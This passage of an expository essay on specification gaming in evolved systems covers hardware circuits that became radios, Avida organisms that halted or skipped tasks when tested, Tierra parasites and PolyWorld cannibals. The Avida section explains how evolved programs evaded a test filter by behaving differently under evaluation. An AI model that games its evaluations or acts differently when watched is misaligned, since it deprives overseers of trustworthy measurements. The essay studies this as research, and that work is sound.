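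Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, but some other circuits scored well without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that its frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from personal computers in the laboratory. A 25 kHz wave completes 50 cycles in two milliseconds, so a stray signal near that frequency could earn a high score by staying steady for only that long.

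This kind of radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell traced the aerial to the printed copper tracks on the board, which the circuits had connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. They confirmed that the input was sensitive by testing many of the circuits that did not oscillate. When someone held a hand near the circuit, the output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell again if that person was electrically grounded. This is good evidence that the circuits could pick up signals from the air, but the evidence that the signals came from the computers is less direct. Bird and Layzell introduce the radio explanation with "it seems", and they do not report switching the computers off to see whether the output stopped.

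The evidence for another dependence is stronger. Some earlier circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current had been flowing to ground through it. One such circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistance.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading a circuit restarted it, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as an electrical charge, that only this order produced.

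### A simpler world than the real one

All of these circuits obeyed the laws of physics, but they used physical effects that the experimenters' simplified picture of the hardware left out. The evolved radios ran on an ordinary power supply and amplified radio waves that were present in the room, whereas Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy that had no source.

For the FPGA, the simplification is the logic gate. A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Engineers can treat it as having two states because they follow rules that make this true, such as using a clock to delay each step until the voltages have settled. Thompson imposed no such rules, so his circuits could use in-between voltages, tiny delays and leakage between neighbouring cells, none of which appears in a logic diagram. Bird and Layzell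 say that the tone circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of this kind, possibly stray capacitance.

Layzell's board was analogue from the start. The mistake was to assume that the circuit consisted only of the ten transistors he had supplied as components. The switches, the copper tracks and the computers across the room could also affect the output.

Bird and Layzell consider it practically impossible for a simulation to evolve a truly new sense, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences a simulated sensor can respond to. A simulated oscillator could not have become a radio unless someone had programmed radio waves. Their argument is right about radio waves but too strong for unplanned influences in general, since the vibrating soft robots benefited from a link between body size and time step that nobody had meant to matter.

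Researchers can correct the physics of a simulation, as Sims could by rewriting his collision code. In a physical experiment, Layzell could not change the electromagnetism his circuits used, so he could only have shielded the board, changed the score or tested the circuits somewhere else.

### Gaming or good engineering

Thompson argued that the point of evolving circuits on real hardware was to let them freely use the silicon's natural behaviour, and that conventional design rules exist partly because people cannot calculate every interaction in a chip. By that standard, the disconnected cells were a success. The circuit also told the two tones apart, which is what the score was meant to measure, and it used very few parts.

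The verdict would change if a manufacturer wanted a design to load onto thousands of chips. The manufacturer would assume that the circuit had to work on any chip of that model, in warm or cold rooms, but Thompson's score measured neither. He called this over-fitting to the conditions of evolution the outstanding problem with his approach.

The radio circuits fail on a more basic point, because an oscillator is supposed to generate a wave and they passed on one that came from elsewhere. They would not be oscillators even if the board never left that laboratory. The circuits that needed the soldering iron are an intermediate case, since they did oscillate but relied on something no user would expect to provide.

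The evolved radio would have been a success if the goal had been a new sensor. The cybernetician Gordon Pask had that goal in 1958, when he grew iron threads in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and rewarded the system with extra current when it behaved as he wanted. In about half a day, he trained it to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell regard the radio as only the second device, after Pask's, to acquire a new sensor in this way, and they valued it for that reason even though it was useless as an oscillator. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and exploits, and Layzell's score did produce both accidental radios and the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency.

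### The reality gap and its mirror image

Gordon and Bentley describe a reality gap between simulated and physical behaviour in electronics. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because the designs relied on behaviour that real components could not reproduce. For instance, simulators often allow extremely high currents. The circuits also evolved at a simulated temperature of exactly 27 °C, so nothing favoured designs that would work at other temperatures.

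Conversely, circuits evolved on hardware can fail in simulation. Layzell's team simulated his oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuits to contain, and the simulated versions did not oscillate. A more accurate simulator might have fixed this, but it would not have removed the differences between one piece of hardware and another. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent.

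Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found the same thing on modern chips. They first loaded a hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The oscillator worked normally again when the chip cooled.

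The evaluator for that oscillator counted pulses for one second and compared the count with a target. The best circuit reached the target, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and its frequency drifted by up to 100 Hz when the researchers kept measuring. They suggest that a one-second test may have been too short to require a regular rhythm, though they also list other possible causes.

Thompson's chip went out of production long ago, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that the tone experiment also worked on a current one, so his result did not depend on an unusual chip.

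Bird and Layzell compare these circuits to organisms that live in nearly constant conditions and become efficient specialists. They note that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings change a lot. Consistent with this, Thompson later continued evolving the tone circuit on five chips held at the limits of temperature and other operating conditions, and Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

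## Avida organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Thompson's circuits came to depend on conditions in the one laboratory where he tested them. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University had a different problem with Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs. He tested new programs outside that world, and programs that behaved differently during the test spread through the population.

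### Programs that copy themselves

In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke trace the system to an attempt to make evolved programs do arithmetic. In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami, working with Avida's forerunner, Tierra, gave programs extra processor time whenever they output the sum of two numbers they had read. Programs evolved to do some simple tasks, but Tierra limited what he could study, and in 1993 he, Ofria and C. Titus Brown began writing a new system.

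An Avida world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. Each organism is a short program with its own simulated processor, and its genome is the program's list of instructions. The standard language has 26 instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Any sequence of instructions will run, so a mutation can make a program useless but can't cause a syntax error.

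To reproduce, an organism sets aside some memory, copies its genome there one instruction at a time, and then executes a "divide" instruction. Avida turns the copy into a new organism and puts it in a cell, usually killing whatever was there. Most mutations happen during copying. The experimenter sets the probability that the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of the correct one.

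Because space is limited, organisms that copy themselves quickly tend to take over. An organism can copy itself faster by using fewer steps or by getting a faster processor. Avida speeds up the processors of organisms that perform certain tasks, mostly logical operations on numbers it gives them. One task is to compare two 32-bit numbers and output a third that marks the positions where they agree. Avida sets an organism's speed at the start of each copying cycle, based on the tasks it performed in the previous cycle, and its offspring starts at the same speed.

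Avida checks only whether an organism's output is correct, not how the organism produced it. The numbers originally had 16 bits, and organisms evolved to guess at random, which often took less time than doing the computation. The developers switched to 32-bit numbers, raising the number of possible answers from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. Ofria and Wilke comment that the organisms had found the most efficient solution to the problem they were given, which differed from the one the developers thought they had set.

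### An attempt to hold replication rates still

Ofria's experiment was part of research on high mutation rates, under which the fastest replicator does not always outcompete slower ones. For example, a fast program might make ten offspring in the time a slow one makes six. If mutations ruin eight of the fast program's offspring but only one of the slow program's, the slow program has five working offspring and the fast one has two.

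*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports a test of this idea with 40 pairs of populations. One population in each pair evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. According to Ofria and Wilke, the researchers then had the two strains in each pair compete, leaving out pairs where the low-mutation strain had no real speed advantage. The faster strain won at low mutation rates, but the strain that had evolved under heavy mutation always won if the researchers raised the mutation rate enough. They called this "survival of the flattest", because a robust organism sits on a low but flat peak, where a small change to its genome does little harm.

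Robustness is hard to study while organisms are also evolving to perform more tasks, because both increase the number of working offspring. Ofria therefore tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

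Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, report that replication rates stayed constant at first and then unexpectedly began to rise again. The system tested mutants and deleted only those that replicated faster than their parents. Because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, organisms evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers, so the system kept them. Back in the population, where the numbers were different, they performed their tasks and replicated faster than their parents had.

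In an earlier account, a 2005 interview with the magazine Discover, Ofria described organisms that stopped processing numbers during the test, rather than organisms that stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have passed the test, because an organism that skipped its tasks would have replicated at about its parent's speed, and one that halted would have had a replication rate of zero. A rule against mutants with a rate of zero would have caught only the organisms that halted. It would also have deleted organisms with lethal mutations, which a study of robustness needs to keep.

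### Why the organisms needed no foresight

Ofria told Discover that the organisms' response to the test was "Let's play dead". This response could evolve without any organism knowing that the test existed or what would happen if it did well. Suppose 1,000 mutants each gain the ability to perform a new task, and an accident in the code of one of them also makes it stall when it reads the number used in the test. The system deletes the other 999. The survivor's descendants inherit both the new ability and the stall, and they replicate faster than the organisms around them.

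Ofria's filter selected for hiding improvements, because it removed every improvement that appeared in the test and kept any that did not, whatever the reason.

Stalling on the test numbers could also do very little to slow an organism's replication outside the test. If the stall depended on one exact 32-bit number, the organism would receive that number by chance about once in 4.3 billion inputs. A less specific trigger, such as any number with a certain pattern of bits, would make it stall more often but would probably be easier for mutation to produce.

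Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither describes the evolved code or gives the number of runs in which this happened. But his explanation fits what happened when he changed the inputs.

### Performing a task only some of the time

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal world, so organisms could not identify the test by any particular number. Lehman and colleagues report that this helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test, and if it survived, it then replicated faster.

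The random inputs probably made this possible, since an ordinary program does the same thing every time it reads the same numbers. For instance, a program that performs a task only when the first number is odd will perform it about half the time.

A toy model shows why selection favours this behaviour. Suppose that a mutant performs a task with probability p. It passes its single test only if it skips the task, which has probability 1 − p. After that it copies at rate 1 + bp, where an unchanged organism copies at rate 1 and b is the bonus for always performing the task. Its descendants are exact copies, so the system never tests them. After n generations, the expected size of the mutant's line, relative to an unchanged line, is

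(1 − p)(1 + bp)ⁿ.

Let p = 0.5 and b = 1, so that an organism that always performed the task would copy twice as fast. Half of these mutants die in the test. Each survivor's line grows 1.5 times as fast per generation as an unchanged one, which makes it about 58 times as large after ten generations. Averaged over the mutants that died and those that survived, the expected line is

0.5 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 29

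times the size of an unchanged one. It is already slightly ahead after two generations. Since an Avida world has a fixed number of cells, the 29 describes the ratio between the two lines and not a growing population.

The test always removes a mutant that always performs the task (p = 1). In this model, a mutant's expected number of descendants after ten generations is highest when p is 9/11, or about 0.82. The test deletes 82 percent of mutants with this p, but their expected number of descendants is still about 72 times that of an unchanged organism.

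The filter fails here because the system tests each mutant only once, while the gain from faster copying compounds. If the system had retested all descendants against the original organism in every generation, the line with p = 0.5 and b = 1 would have changed by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 per generation. After ten generations, it would have shrunk to about 6 percent of the size of an unchanged line. But repeated testing can also fail if the bonus is large enough. With b = 3, the factor is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so the line grows even though the test removes half its members in every generation.

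Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. In the toy model, the check compares 1 + bp directly with 1, so it can detect any advantage the organism has. An organism could still escape deletion by skipping its tasks, but it would then get no reward for them.

Organisms in Avida competed without a set target, but Ofria had added a rule that no mutant should replicate faster than its parent. The organisms clearly gamed this rule, because they stopped replicating when tested but replicated faster than their parents outside the test.

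### A copy loop that checked every second step

Avida organisms also surprised researchers in how they copied themselves. Lehman and colleagues recount that reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that its data fell into two groups. The researchers found that the groups differed mainly in genome size. One had genomes close to the ancestor's 50 instructions, and the other had genomes about twice as long.

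The ancestor copied itself with a loop that copied one instruction, checked whether it was the last one in the genome, and repeated if it was not. In some organisms, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check came only after every two copies. This still worked in a genome with an even number of instructions, because the last instruction was always the second of a pair.

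When a genome has an odd number of instructions, the loop misses the end on its first pass because it copies two instructions between checks. In a genome of 51 instructions, the program copies instructions 49 and 50, then checks whether it has finished. It has not, so it copies instruction 51 and then instruction 1 before checking again. The second pass continues with instructions 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and so on up to 50 and 51. This time the check comes right after the last instruction, so the loop stops, and the offspring has 102 instructions.

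Since 102 is even, the offspring can use the same faulty loop to copy its own genome exactly once. This would explain why the data showed two groups rather than a series of ever longer genomes.

Ofria and Wilke call such changes implicit mutations, which come from the parent's own copying code rather than from Avida's random errors. Experimenters can set Avida to discard offspring that have them. The doubling was unintended, but it may not have been an exploit. A longer genome takes more steps to copy, and Lehman and colleagues do not report that doubling gave the organisms an advantage. They compare it to biology, where whole genomes also sometimes duplicate.

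### Mutation rates that fell too low

Experimenters normally set Avida's mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) let it evolve, to test whether selection would settle on the rate that produced the most long-term adaptation. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but nothing new can evolve without mutation, so an intermediate rate should be best.

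The researchers first found the best mutation rate by testing 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 runs of each. Every run started with 3,600 identical organisms, each with a genome of 100 instructions, and lasted about 15,000 generations. Avida rewarded 77 logical functions, and an organism's processor speed doubled for each one it performed, the same bonus as b = 1 in the toy model. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, which raised fitness by the equivalent of about 48 doublings on average.

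Clune and colleagues then made the mutation rate heritable, with a 50 percent chance of changing slightly at each replication. Some populations started at 10 mutations per genome and others at 0.001. Both groups ended far below the best rate, and those that started high passed through it on the way down. Fitness rose by only about 15 doublings in the populations that started high and about four in those that started low. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution turned mutations off entirely, which slightly overstates the result, since the rates became very low but did not reach zero.

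To find out why, Clune and colleagues had organisms with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical ones that did not mutate. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in all 50 contests, each time in fewer than 40 generations. The winners could not adapt any further, but nearly all of their rivals' mutations were useless or harmful, and each contest ended before a rare helpful mutation could make up for the rest.

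Some improvements can take a long time to evolve because they require several mutations, and the first ones make the organism worse. Biologists call this a fitness valley. Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier Avida experiment in which 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to compare two numbers. In three of the 23, the mutation just before the one that produced this ability was harmful, in the worst case halving the replication rate. When the researchers reversed these harmful mutations, the organisms lost the ability.

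Clune and colleagues tested the effect of valleys in a much simpler version of Avida. Genomes had ten positions, each holding an A or a B, and fitness depended only on how many of each there were. The favoured letter changed every 300 generations, so populations always had something to adapt to. The researchers created valleys by giving the lowest possible fitness to genomes with intermediate numbers of the two letters. With no valley, or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. With wide valleys, they evolved to be orders of magnitude too low, even though wider valleys raised the best rate.

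They also ran contests between organisms with a rate of 0.24 mutations per genome, the best rate for one of the wider valleys, and organisms with a rate of 0.06. When all of them started on the same side of the valley, the low-rate organisms took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one high-rate organism started on the far side, so that its lineage did not have to wait for the right mutations, the low-rate organisms never took over. Every change of season gave low-rate organisms another chance to take over. Each success also made the next one more likely, because a population with fewer mutations takes longer to cross a valley.

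Unlike Ofria's organisms, these did not break any rules or exploit a flaw in the simulated world. But the result matters to engineers who let an evolutionary algorithm adjust its own mutation rate. This method had worked on simple problems but often failed on complex ones. Clune and colleagues think fitness valleys explain the difference. They expect a high fixed rate to work better than a self-adjusted one on many complex problems, although the right rate will depend on the problem.

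## Tierra and PolyWorld, two worlds without a fitness function

Ofria's organisms gamed a rule that he had deliberately added to Avida. Tierra, the older system that Avida grew from, had no such rule and no rewarded tasks. Its programs only had to copy themselves before the system removed them. In PolyWorld, a simulated landscape that Larry Yaeger built at Apple, selection also depended on survival alone once a population could sustain itself. Organisms in both worlds evolved to live off one another. Thomas Ray presented Tierra's parasites as part of a digital ecology, while PolyWorld's "indolent cannibals" are on Krakovna's public list of specification gaming.

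### A memory full of self-copying programs

Tierra is a simulated computer. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray likens processor time to energy and memory to space. The memory, which he called the soup, usually had room for about 60,000 instructions, and a run began with a single 80-instruction program. Each program had its own simulated processor, with a few registers (slots that hold one number each) and an instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next.

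The programs took turns, each running a few instructions at a time. Ray could choose how the length of a turn depended on a program's size. Equal turns favoured small programs, which needed fewer steps to copy themselves. Turns proportional to size favoured neither small nor large programs.

When the soup was 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs from the top of a queue, which new programs joined at the bottom. A program usually moved up one place when one of its instructions failed, and it could move down by successfully running either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tended to die early, and the risk of death generally rose with age.

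Ray also made copying unreliable, with about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Bits elsewhere in the soup flipped at a lower rate.

A program in Tierra could write only to the block of memory it occupied and to one more block that it could reserve for an offspring. But it could read and run any other program's code. Most of what later evolved depended on this rule.

### Finding code by its pattern

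In most machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact address of its target. Tierra's jumps search for a pattern instead, an idea Ray took from the way proteins bind through complementary shapes. Two of the language's 32 instructions serve only as marks, 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 moves the instruction pointer to the nearest code marked with the opposite pattern, 1110. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions in each direction and continues past the edge of the program.

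Ray's first program, which he called the ancestor, used 48 of its 80 instructions as marks. To reproduce, it searched for the patterns at its beginning (1111) and end (1110), calculated its size from the two addresses, and reserved that much memory. It then called its copy procedure, which began with the pattern 1100. The procedure copied the program one instruction at a time and returned control to the main code. A "divide" instruction then gave the copy its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps.

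### A parasite of 45 instructions

A single flipped bit could turn the ancestor's descendants into parasites. The copy procedure begins with the pattern 1100. If the third mark changes from 0 to 1, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation finds the false end first and calculates its size as 45 instructions instead of 80.

The mutant also can't find its own copy procedure any more because it is still searching for 1100, so the search continues into a neighbouring program and finds the copy procedure there. A copy procedure copies whatever the running processor's registers point to. The mutant's registers hold its own address and the number 45, so the neighbour's code copies the mutant's first 45 instructions and then returns control to the mutant.

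The offspring can measure itself, reserve memory and divide, but it has no copy procedure, so it can reproduce only if a host is within range of its search. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger in 1992 that this was like reading a newspaper over someone's shoulder.

The host loses nothing directly, since the parasite runs the host's code on its own processor. But the parasite has to copy only 45 instructions, so given equal processor time it reproduces faster than its host and competes with it for memory. Parasites can't replace their hosts completely, because when hosts become scarce, their searches for host code fail, and each failure counts as an error that can move them closer to being killed by the reaper. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

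Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to them. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. He does not explain how the resistance worked.

Occasionally, parasites of 51 instructions got past the hosts' immunity. Ray tested one that descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one of the original 45. It coexisted with an immune host that 14 other 51-instruction programs had failed to invade.

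### Hosts that captured the parasite's processor

Programs that exploited the parasites evolved next. Ray called them hyperparasites, and the one he describes had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. Its copy procedure jumped to the hyperparasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the program that had called it. The hyperparasite also measured itself again after every copy, which put its own address and size into the registers. Once a parasite called this copy procedure, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite from then on.

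Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of closely related programs. From these evolved "social" programs of 61 instructions, which could reproduce only next to their own kind. To return to its beginning, a social program jumped to a pattern that its kind carried at the end. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the instruction pointer landed in that neighbour's tail, ran off the end, and entered the original program at its start. Ray thinks this evolved because it let programs be smaller. They marked their code with patterns of three marks instead of four, which left only eight possible patterns, and sharing jumps in this way let some patterns serve two purposes.

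Cheaters with 27 instructions then evolved. A cheater that lay between two social programs caught the instruction pointer as it passed from one to the other. It put its own address and size into the registers, then sent the pointer into the second program, past the code that program used to measure itself. The second program's code then copied the cheater.

This sequence took about a billion instructions. Ray had hoped that organisms would exploit one another, but he told the Messenger that he'd had no idea so many types would appear.

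Parasites also increased the variety of hosts. In one experiment, Ray started with 20 host programs of different sizes and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. He likened the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others from dying out, though he reports only this one comparison of runs with and without it.

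### Eating, mating and fighting in PolyWorld

Yaeger wrote in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior* that he wanted to create artificial life as close as possible to real life. PolyWorld is a flat plain where food grows at random and barriers may block movement. Its organisms have simple colour vision and neural networks of up to about 200 neurons, and these networks continue to learn during an organism's life. Genes determine each organism's size, strength and maximum speed, and how its neurons connect.

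Seven of the neurons control behaviour, including moving, eating, mating and fighting. An organism eats by standing on food while its eating neuron is active enough. Two organisms that overlap have a child if both their mating neurons are above a threshold. They fight if either one attacks. The damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and energy, and on how active its fighting neuron is.

In PolyWorld, every action uses energy, and so does having a brain. Each organism has two stores of energy, which Yaeger called health energy and food-value energy. Eating fills both stores and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the victim's health energy. An organism with no health energy dies and turns into a piece of food containing its remaining food-value energy, so a killed organism can still provide plenty of energy to whatever eats it.

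PolyWorld does use a fitness function at first. If the population falls below a minimum, the program adds organisms. Some are random, and others are offspring of the organisms with the highest scores for eating, mating, moving, living out their life span and dying with energy to spare. Once births alone can sustain the population, the program stops adding organisms and the score no longer matters. Births were enough from the start in some runs and never became enough in others.

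### The indolent cannibals

Several ways of life evolved repeatedly in PolyWorld. Yaeger named one group the indolent cannibals. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. Yaeger writes that they were most common before he required parents to give some of their energy to their offspring. Until then, a child's starting energy did not come from its parents, and he describes it as an essentially free source of energy.

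Yaeger gives no figures for the old rule, so the ones here are made up. Suppose a newborn starts with 50 units of energy and each parent uses 2 to mate. Parents who immediately kill and eat the child gain up to 46 units between them, minus the energy they use to fight and eat, and they can then do it again. If the 50 units instead come from the parents' own stores, eating the child can at most return what they gave it, so they lose energy overall.

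In the version Yaeger published, a gene sets the fraction of its energy each parent gives the child, and the child starts with the sum of the two contributions. After this change, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect.

A copy of Krakovna's list, posted under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, correctly identifies the flaw, which was that giving birth required no energy. It describes the behaviour as a sedentary life of mating with offspring and eating them. Yaeger says only that the organisms ate each other. They presumably ate some of their offspring, since they stayed close to them. But populations of this kind still evolved when Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, and he concluded that they benefited mainly from having mates nearby.

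This is compatible with his remark about free energy. If every newborn received energy without its parents losing any, it could live on that energy, mate with a neighbour and die. A colony might have lasted for generations this way with little or no food, and any meat would have provided extra energy. But Yaeger does not say whether he removed the meat before or after he changed the rule for births, so his experiment can't confirm this explanation.

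### The argument that nothing was gamed

Tierra's parasites and PolyWorld's cannibals did only what their worlds' rules allowed. One view is that neither gamed anything, because nobody had specified what they should do. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own fitness functions would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours. Ray wanted that divergence in Tierra, so it can hardly count as a failure there.

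This view fits the parasites. Ray let programs run each other's code, and he wrote that the operating system's design would determine whether relationships such as parasite and host were possible. The 45-instruction parasite would be a cheat only if Ray had intended every program to use its own copying code, and he had not.

It also clearly implies that the cannibals weren't cheating. They survived and reproduced, which was all PolyWorld required of a self-sustaining population. Yaeger then changed the rule and called the new arrangement "proper energy balancing", but he was correcting his own mistake, and the correction doesn't show that the organisms cheated by benefiting from it.

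But this defence would also excuse Sims's twitching swimmers, which likewise got their energy from a programmer's mistake and not from a carelessly chosen score. If twitching is an exploit because it draws free energy from a faulty calculation, then the cannibals' way of life seems to be one too, because it draws free energy from a faulty rule about births.

### The argument that rules have a purpose

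The other view is that a world's rules reflect their designer's intentions even if the organisms have no goal. There is good evidence of what Yaeger intended in PolyWorld. Organisms had to replace the energy they used, larger bodies used more energy to move, and a dead organism became food containing its stored energy. Yaeger described the world as an energy-balancing problem. He also plotted the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum, which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. Births that took no energy from the parents undermined the balance he intended.

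On this view, the cannibals did exploit a flaw, but it was the free energy rather than the cannibalism or the indolence. The colonies that later appeared in corners behaved in much the same way, but parents had to supply their children's energy, so they no longer exploited the old rule. Other populations also found easy ways to live that didn't depend on free energy. In a world without edges, Yaeger's "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat or mate, and met enough food and partners to survive. He found them uninteresting, but they used energy with every step.

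Krakovna's list gives the intended goal in PolyWorld as surviving and reproducing "in a biologically plausible manner". This resembles Yaeger's aim of making artificial life as lifelike as possible, but the wording is too vague to identify the problem. Many real animals eat their young, so the implausible part would be a child whose energy comes from nowhere.

The weakness of this approach is that people can easily invent an intention after seeing a result they dislike. Surprise is not enough evidence that a result went against the designer's intention, since Ray was surprised by organisms he was glad to have. A stronger case needs evidence from the rest of the design or from what the designer wrote about it.

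That kind of evidence mostly indicates that the parasites were not gaming the specification. Ray protected each program's memory so that others could not easily destroy its code, but he knowingly let them read and run it. Parasites stayed within both rules. Hyperparasites are a slightly harder case because they took over processor time that the system had given to another program. But Ray's rules protected memory, not processor time, and he listed the exploitation of other organisms' energy among the things that evolved in Tierra.

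### A program that reserved twice the memory it needed

Tierra also produced a less famous organism that does seem to have exploited a flaw. Ray found it at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. It was 36 instructions long, but it doubled its calculated size before reserving memory for its offspring, so each offspring occupied 72 places in memory. In this run, the length of an organism's turn equaled the amount of memory it occupied, so the organism got twice the processor time its real length would have given it.

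The copy loop used the doubled size to count down the instructions still to be copied, so the program subtracted two for every instruction it copied, and the loop still stopped after 36. It also copied three instructions on each pass through the loop, a technique human programmers use to save time. Copying an instruction took six steps on average, compared with ten for the ancestor, and the program's double share of processor time made this equivalent to three steps.

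The unused memory had a drawback, because filling the soup triggers the reaper. But the reaper removes whichever program is at the top of its queue, so the harm probably fell mostly on other programs.

Ray made turns proportional to size so that selection would not favour small or large programs. He measured size by the memory a program occupied, which normally matched its length. This program gained an advantage by making its memory differ from its length, much as the cannibals gained from the mismatch between the birth rule and the energy budget it was supposed to fit.

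Ray nevertheless described the doubling simply as another adaptation, and he doesn't report changing the rule to stop it. The doubling therefore wouldn't count as an exploit if we judged it by whether the designer would keep the behaviour, but it would if we judged it by the purpose of the rule. The rule's purpose is the better test in a world without a goal, and the designer's reaction mainly shows whether the exploit matters to the experiment. This one did Ray no harm because he was interested in what evolution would produce. If he had been using the run to compare how efficiently programs of different sizes copied themselves, the doubled turns would have spoiled the comparison.

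## Evolving flying machines in Minecraft

Researchers who evolve machines in Minecraft work with rules that a games company wrote for human players, whereas Thomas Ray and Larry Yaeger wrote the rules of their own worlds. Minecraft is a building game made of cubic blocks, which players have used to build a walking robot, a word processor and an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. In *EvoCraft*, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve something much simpler, a machine that keeps moving, and failed. Medina, Richey and colleagues succeeded three years later by scoring the machines differently, but copies of the same design accumulated under one of their methods for encouraging variety.

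### Blocks, pistons and redstone

Apart from sand, gravel and a few others, Minecraft blocks do not fall, and they stay in mid-air if a player puts them there. A flying machine therefore needs no lift, and anything that can push itself along without support will fly. Sims's tall creatures scored well by falling over, which they could not have done in Minecraft.

Flying machines move using pistons. When a piston receives power, its head extends by one block and pushes the blocks in front of it, then retracts when the power stops. An ordinary piston leaves the pushed blocks where they are, while a sticky piston pulls back the block touching its head. Each piston can push at most 12 blocks, according to the Minecraft Wiki. Pistons have no recoil, so one hanging in the air can push all 12 without moving backwards.

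A slime block sticks to the movable blocks on all its sides and takes them along when a piston moves it. This lets one piston move a whole cluster instead of a single row.

Redstone is the game's version of electricity. Most sources of redstone power break when a piston pushes them, but a redstone block does not, so a machine can carry its own power supply, which never runs out. Another useful part is the observer, a sensor that gives off a short pulse of power when the block in front of it changes.

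A Minecraft server updates the world at most 20 times a second, and each update is called a tick. A ten-second test covers 200 ticks if the server keeps up. If the calculations for a tick take longer than 50 milliseconds, the world slows down, and a machine tested for a fixed number of real seconds gets fewer ticks in which to move. Grbic and colleagues found that their laptop could run about 1,200 small flying machines at once before this happened.

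### One cycle of a flying machine

Grbic and colleagues built a flying machine by hand for comparison. Its lower layer has five blocks. From back to front, they are a piston, a slime block, a sticky piston, another piston and, after one empty space, another slime block. A redstone block sits on top of each slime block. The ordinary pistons face forward and the sticky piston faces backward.

The coordinates and the rules for pistons imply a cycle like this one:

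1. The rear piston extends. It pushes the rear slime block, the sticky piston and the front piston one place forward, which closes the gap in front of them.
2. The front piston now gets power from the front redstone block. It pushes the front slime block forward, and the redstone block goes with it. This takes the power away again, so the front piston retracts and leaves a new gap.
3. The rear piston has also lost its power, because the rear redstone block moved away with the slime block underneath it. It retracts and is left one place behind the rest of the machine.
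4. The sticky piston extends backward and pushes the rear slime block against the rear piston, and the two stick together. The rear redstone block has moved back as well, so the sticky piston loses power. It retracts and pulls both the slime block and the rear piston forward.

Every part has now moved forward one block, and the cycle can repeat. The machine covers 17 blocks in ten seconds, or about one block every 12 ticks. An eighth block, made of quartz, only starts the machine. Placing the quartz on top of the sticky piston presumably makes that piston check whether it has power.

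If any step fails to trigger the next, the machine stops. Flying machines are hard to evolve because a structure can have most of these parts in the right places and still push only once.

### A power rule that players reported as a bug

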